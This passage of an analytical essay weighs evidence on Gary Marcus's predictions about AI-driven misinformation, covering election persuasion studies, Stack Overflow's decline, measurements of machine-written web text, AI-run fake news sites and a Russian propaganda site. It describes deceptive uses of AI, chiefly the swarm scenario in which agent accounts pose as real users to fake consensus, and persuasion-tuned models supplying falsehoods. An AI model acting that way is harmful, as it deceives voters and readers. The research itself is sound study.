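Marcus's claim about opinions has stronger experimental support. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Among about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In 2025, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points in Canada (about 1,500 participants) and Poland (about 2,100). These effects are larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements.

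A second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), compared 19 language models in more than 91,000 conversations about 707 political issues. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that each tenfold increase in a model's computing power made it about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade made a larger difference, and a small organisation can afford such training.

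Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the most persuasive models supplied the most information and also the most misinformation. David Rand, who worked on both studies, does not think lies are more compelling than truth. This suggests that falsehood is a side effect of a model producing as many claims as it can, so pushing a model to be more persuasive can make it less reliable.

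Researchers paid the participants to talk with the model, and those in the election study knew it would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes. But in a real campaign, someone has to get voters to start the conversation and continue it. If one voter in a hundred had such a conversation and moved four points, the average across the electorate would move by 0.04 points. A shift of a few points on an attitude scale also may not change a person's vote.

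Voters would also hear from the other side, whose supporters might call the chatbot biased. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions over three exchanges and was less successful when they saw it as politically biased.

Labeling messages as AI-written seems to help less. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages about public policies moved readers' views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Almost 95% of those who saw an AI label believed it, but the label did not significantly change how far their views moved. Marcus and Altman had both asked for ways to identify AI content. Labels may have other uses, such as tracing who is responsible, but this result gives little reason to expect them to protect voters from persuasion.

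None of these experiments quite tests what Marcus told the Senate. He feared that chatbots would covertly influence people through biases from their training data, whereas the models in the election study were instructed to argue for a candidate and did so openly. An unplanned bias would probably have a weaker effect in any one conversation, but it would reach people easily because users start the conversations themselves. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics. That low use limited the danger at the time, but the danger grows as more people turn to chatbots for news.

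### The 2026 midterms and AI swarms

*Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025), which looked ahead to the US elections of November 2026, agreed that AI had caused no widespread catastrophe in 2024 but warned against mistaking that for stability. By June 2026, AI had overtaken skilled human persuaders, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). That July, NPR reported that AI could make political text messages "more effective and annoying". Campaigns can text voters without waiting for them to open a chatbot, which partly avoids the problem of reach. The low counts from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to the midterms.

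By then Marcus had contributed to a different warning, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues' *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which has 22 authors and appeared in *Science* on January 22, 2026. In a draft from the previous year, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents (programs that can plan and act with little supervision) that keep lasting identities and memories. The agents work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adjust to people's reactions as they go, and can operate across several platforms.

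A swarm of fake users is dangerous because its messages agree, whereas the many false articles Marcus imagined in 2022 might have contradicted one another. Thousands of fake users could join different communities, adopt their slang, and like one another's posts until an opinion seemed popular. People judge a view partly by how many others appear to hold it, so the deception could work even if no post were false.

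This partly answers the case against the quantity argument, because agents that win followers inside a community increase the number of people who see a message, and apparent agreement may make the message more convincing. Schroeder and colleagues also concede to the sceptics in the draft that 1% of users saw 70% of the content in Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the limits of human operators, which AI could remove. That hypothesis is reasonable, but the experience of expensive legal campaigns suggests that labour was not the only obstacle.

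Schroeder and colleagues are also more cautious than Marcus, who had called the tidal wave "almost certain". They describe the harms as "conditional claims that may materialize", depending on how platforms rank posts and earn money. They also mention trends that could reduce the harms, such as greater reliance on verified news outlets.

Their remedies again rely on the platforms, which would search continuously for accounts that act together in statistically unlikely ways, with outside audits to check the results. Platforms that refuse could lose access to advertising markets or app stores. Unlike the ban on misleading content that Marcus proposed in 2022, this approach largely spares platforms from deciding what is misleading. But real grassroots movements also post in sudden bursts, and a well-trained swarm could learn to imitate them.

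## False and machine-written text online, from December 2022 to 2026

Marcus expected chatbots to produce large amounts of misinformation, and his first example was Stack Overflow. He feared that wrong answers from ChatGPT would fill the site until programmers left it. Activity there is easier to track than effects on an election, because the site publishes the date of every question.

Programmers did leave. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these counts from the site's own database:

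| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016, the busiest year | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

In July 2026 users asked 1,442 questions, little more than 1% of the monthly average for 2022. The database omits deleted questions, so the true fall is probably steeper. The counts don't show how many people still read the roughly 24 million older questions. The decline began well before ChatGPT. Annual questions fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and the site already had a reputation for hostile moderation.

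Bad answers could have driven programmers away, as Marcus feared, or programmers could simply have started asking ChatGPT instead. del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users were less likely to switch. Two cover mathematics, which the early ChatGPT did badly. The other two serve programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT is officially unavailable. Their model is

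log(posts) = *α* + *λ* + *β* × *T*

where *α* is a constant for each site, *λ* is a constant for each week, and *T* is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise. They estimated *β* at −0.163, which means that ChatGPT reduced posting by 1 − *e*^−0.163, or 15%, on average over six months. By the end of that period the reduction had reached about 25%.

Votes on new answers did not get worse, although they should have if bad answers were taking over. In a survey, programmers who used ChatGPT were also slightly less likely to post than similar programmers who didn't. But votes are an imperfect guide because people can like a fluent wrong answer. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) cites a test in which users preferred ChatGPT's answers to accepted human ones about a third of the time, usually for their style, although the answers were often wrong.

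The kinds of question that disappeared are better evidence, because if bad answers had ruined the site, people with hard or unusual questions should have left too. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI model sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions made up 33% of the total before ChatGPT and 7% three years later, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Easy questions declined mainly on popular topics, where language models had the most text to learn from. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that questions on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's launch, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%.

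Marcus was right that ChatGPT endangered Stack Overflow, but mostly wrong about how. He expected its wrong answers to spoil the site, but programmers left to use ChatGPT instead. His prediction did depend on wrong answers flooding in, and moderators banned ChatGPT's answers within five days of its release. They explained that the answers read well, were often wrong and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. The ban may have prevented the outcome he feared.

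Some machine-written answers probably got past similar bans on related sites. Liu examined 3.8 million answers on 170 of these sites, excluding Stack Overflow, and counted 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "furthermore". By the second quarter of 2023, use of these words was about 14% above its earlier trend. Liu also made 1,000 comparison lists of ordinary words, and use of the words on any one list rose no more than about 7%. The increase was largest on sites where people seldom edited their answers, and absent where they edited most. Word counts can't show who used a chatbot or whether the answers were wrong.

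### How much text machines now write

The volume of machine-written text on the wider web has grown about as sharply as Marcus expected. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of publicly accessible pages contained text that a language model had written or revised. The share was near zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. The sample of 5.1 million pages comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies much of the open web about once a month.

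The share is higher among new pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English-language sites from the Internet Archive and estimated that the share among newly published ones had reached roughly 35% by mid-2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which found that AI wrote most of the text in about half of new English-language articles, a proportion that has barely changed since early 2025. Graphite counted only articles and lists. The proportion among new articles can level off while the share of all pages keeps rising, because new pages with a higher share are added to older ones with a lower share.

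*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) found signs of AI writing in 10% of English-language pages from July 2026. The figure was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and those pages may differ from the rest.

All four teams used software that detects patterns typical of language models' writing. Pew used Open Pangram, a small language model trained to score a text from 0 (human) to 1 (machine). Pew counted any page that scored at least 0.2, so the 10% includes pages that a person wrote and AI edited. Visokay and colleagues combined Open Pangram with Binoculars, which tests how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. The other two teams also used Pangram's detectors, and one of them, Graphite, used two rival detectors as well. The estimates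 therefore aren't independent, and a flaw in Pangram's software could affect all of them.

A detector can miss machine-written pages or flag human ones. If *p* is the true share of machine-written pages, *s* the proportion of them that the detector catches, and *f* the proportion of human pages it wrongly flags, then the share it flags is

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

and the true share is *p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which people must have written. If it catches 80% of machine-written pages, then Pew's 10% corresponds to a true share of

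(0.10 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01) = 11%

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with separate error rates for different languages and kinds of site. But detector errors alone could explain the difference between 10% and 24% only if the detector missed more than 60% of machine-written pages. The samples probably also differ in important ways. For example, Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

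Much of the new text is on pages that few people are likely to visit. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group and 11.6% in the most connected. The two lowest groups, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth. AI text is not necessarily deceptive, since a dog walker might use ChatGPT just to describe the business.

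### Whether the text is false

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web became less accurate as machine-written text spread. They compared the share of AI text with the rate of false statements for each month from August 2022 to May 2025 and found no significant relationship (correlation −0.19, *p* = 0.27), although 75% of the Americans they surveyed believed they were encountering more falsehoods.

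This is modest evidence against the tidal wave of misinformation Marcus predicted. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, annotators checked claims from only about 250 websites, and the method caught only statements that they could clearly refute, so a vague or misleading article would pass. The statistical test was also weak. With 33 monthly data points, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value was about 0.47 or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate decline in accuracy.

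Fake news sites are closer to what Marcus had in mind. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and sells its data, identified 49 news sites written almost entirely by AI in its first count, in 2023. By March 2026 it had found 3,006, according to Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, and its list later reached 3,749. To be listed, a site must meet all four of these conditions:

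- There is clear evidence that AI produces a substantial portion of its content.
- There is strong evidence that it publishes this content without significant human oversight.
- An average reader could assume that human journalists write it.
- It does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

None of these conditions requires a false story, so the list counts deceptive presentation, although Sadeghi and colleagues say that such sites often originate false claims. One site rewrote a satirical article about the suicide of a supposed psychiatrist to Israel's prime minister, and the story went viral as news. Part of the list's recent growth may come from better searching, because NewsGuard now uses Pangram's software to flag candidate sites for its analysts to check.

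These sites confirm Marcus's prediction that scammers would build rings of fake sites. NewsGuard found 36 Italian-language sites that shared one postal address, and 141 brands whose advertisements funded AI-written sites.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

Marcus's prediction about states has had one unusually direct test. DC Weekly posed as an American news site until December 2023, when the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. The site had switched to AI partway through its run, and *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the operation before and after the switch.

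Until September 20, 2023, the operators copied articles almost word for word from other outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. They then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a slant they chose, taking the articles largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes. One note described an article's tone as critical of American support for Ukraine and cynical about NATO.

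Daily output rose 2.4-fold. The operators had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the slowdown as their baseline. They can't rule out that the operators made other changes at the same time, such as hiring staff.

The range of topics also seemed to widen. The researchers had software divide the articles into 28 topics and estimate how much of each article belonged to each topic. They then calculated each article's entropy,

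*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic *i*. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is a questionable measure of the site's range, because it records how mixed each article is. A site that published 28 articles, each entirely on a different topic, would score zero. The wider choice of sources is better evidence, since AI let the operators adapt mainstream and Russian-language articles that they could not have used unchanged.

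The researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the site's switch to AI. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI increased the site's output without significantly reducing its persuasiveness, at least on this subject. The experiment didn't measure how many people would have read the articles outside a survey.

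The case supports Marcus's claim that states would use language models to fill fake websites, but it fits less well with his view that propagandists benefit from unreliable text. According to Wack and colleagues, most of the articles probably served to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper. The operators planted more than a dozen carefully invented stories among them, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated the yacht story on social media, as did members of the US Congress. The site had to look credible to pass off such stories, so the model's stray notes were a liability.

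### Propaganda that chatbots repeat

Propaganda that few people read could still have influence if chatbots repeat it. The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Kremlin sites run from Moscow. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time, and concluded that the network had "infected" Western AI tools. If so, the network could get around the limits on human attention that sceptics cite against Marcus's warning.

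Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed this later in 2025, in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their smaller test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. They thought the chatbots used such sites mainly when reliable outlets had written little about a subject. If so, publishing more propaganda would have little effect on answers about well-covered news, but it could still affect answers about obscure claims that nobody has debunked. NewsGuard asked about claims the network was already spreading, so its 33% is not the rate an ordinary user would encounter. Neither test can show that the chatbots gave false answers because the network published so much.

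NewsGuard's other audits show that chatbots remain unreliable on contested news. Leading tools repeated false claims more than a third of the time in August 2025 and more than 28% of the time in January 2026. In the summer of 2026, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time. NewsGuard chooses topics on which falsehoods are circulating, so these figures are a poor guide to how well chatbots answer questions about cooking or code. Programmers' move away from Stack Overflow suggests that they find chatbots good enough for much of their work.

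### Whether language models can fight misinformation

Marcus also wrote that language models are "great at generating misinformation, but poor at fighting it". The best-known evidence against the second claim is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three exchanges. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged one misleading and none false.

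This is strong evidence that a language model can argue people out of false beliefs, which Marcus seems not to have expected. But the researchers had recruited the participants, as in the election experiments. A propagandist can also instruct the model to argue for a conspiracy theory.

Marcus proposed connecting language models to reliable stores of knowledge, and this remedy has held up better than his pessimism about the models. When NewsGuard tested three voice assistants, ChatGPT and Gemini readily produced audio of false claims, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined. NewsGuard attributed the difference to Alexa+'s access to accurate news sources. NewsGuard offers such data to AI companies and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the explanation is plausible.

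### Marcus's own verdict

In *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, Marcus recalled his warnings about "the mass spread of misinformation", a worsening web and more online scams, and declared that "it's all happening", though he gave no figures there. The growth of machine-written pages and fake news sites supports him on the amount being produced. The evidence for mass spread, which depends on what people read and believe, is much weaker.

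davegoldblatt (2026), in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, scored 2,218 claims from 474 of his newsletter posts against evidence available by March 2, 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked, and did best on specific technical criticisms. Claude and ChatGPT did the scoring, so the verdict rests on the judgement of systems that, according to Marcus, have no mechanism for verifying truth.
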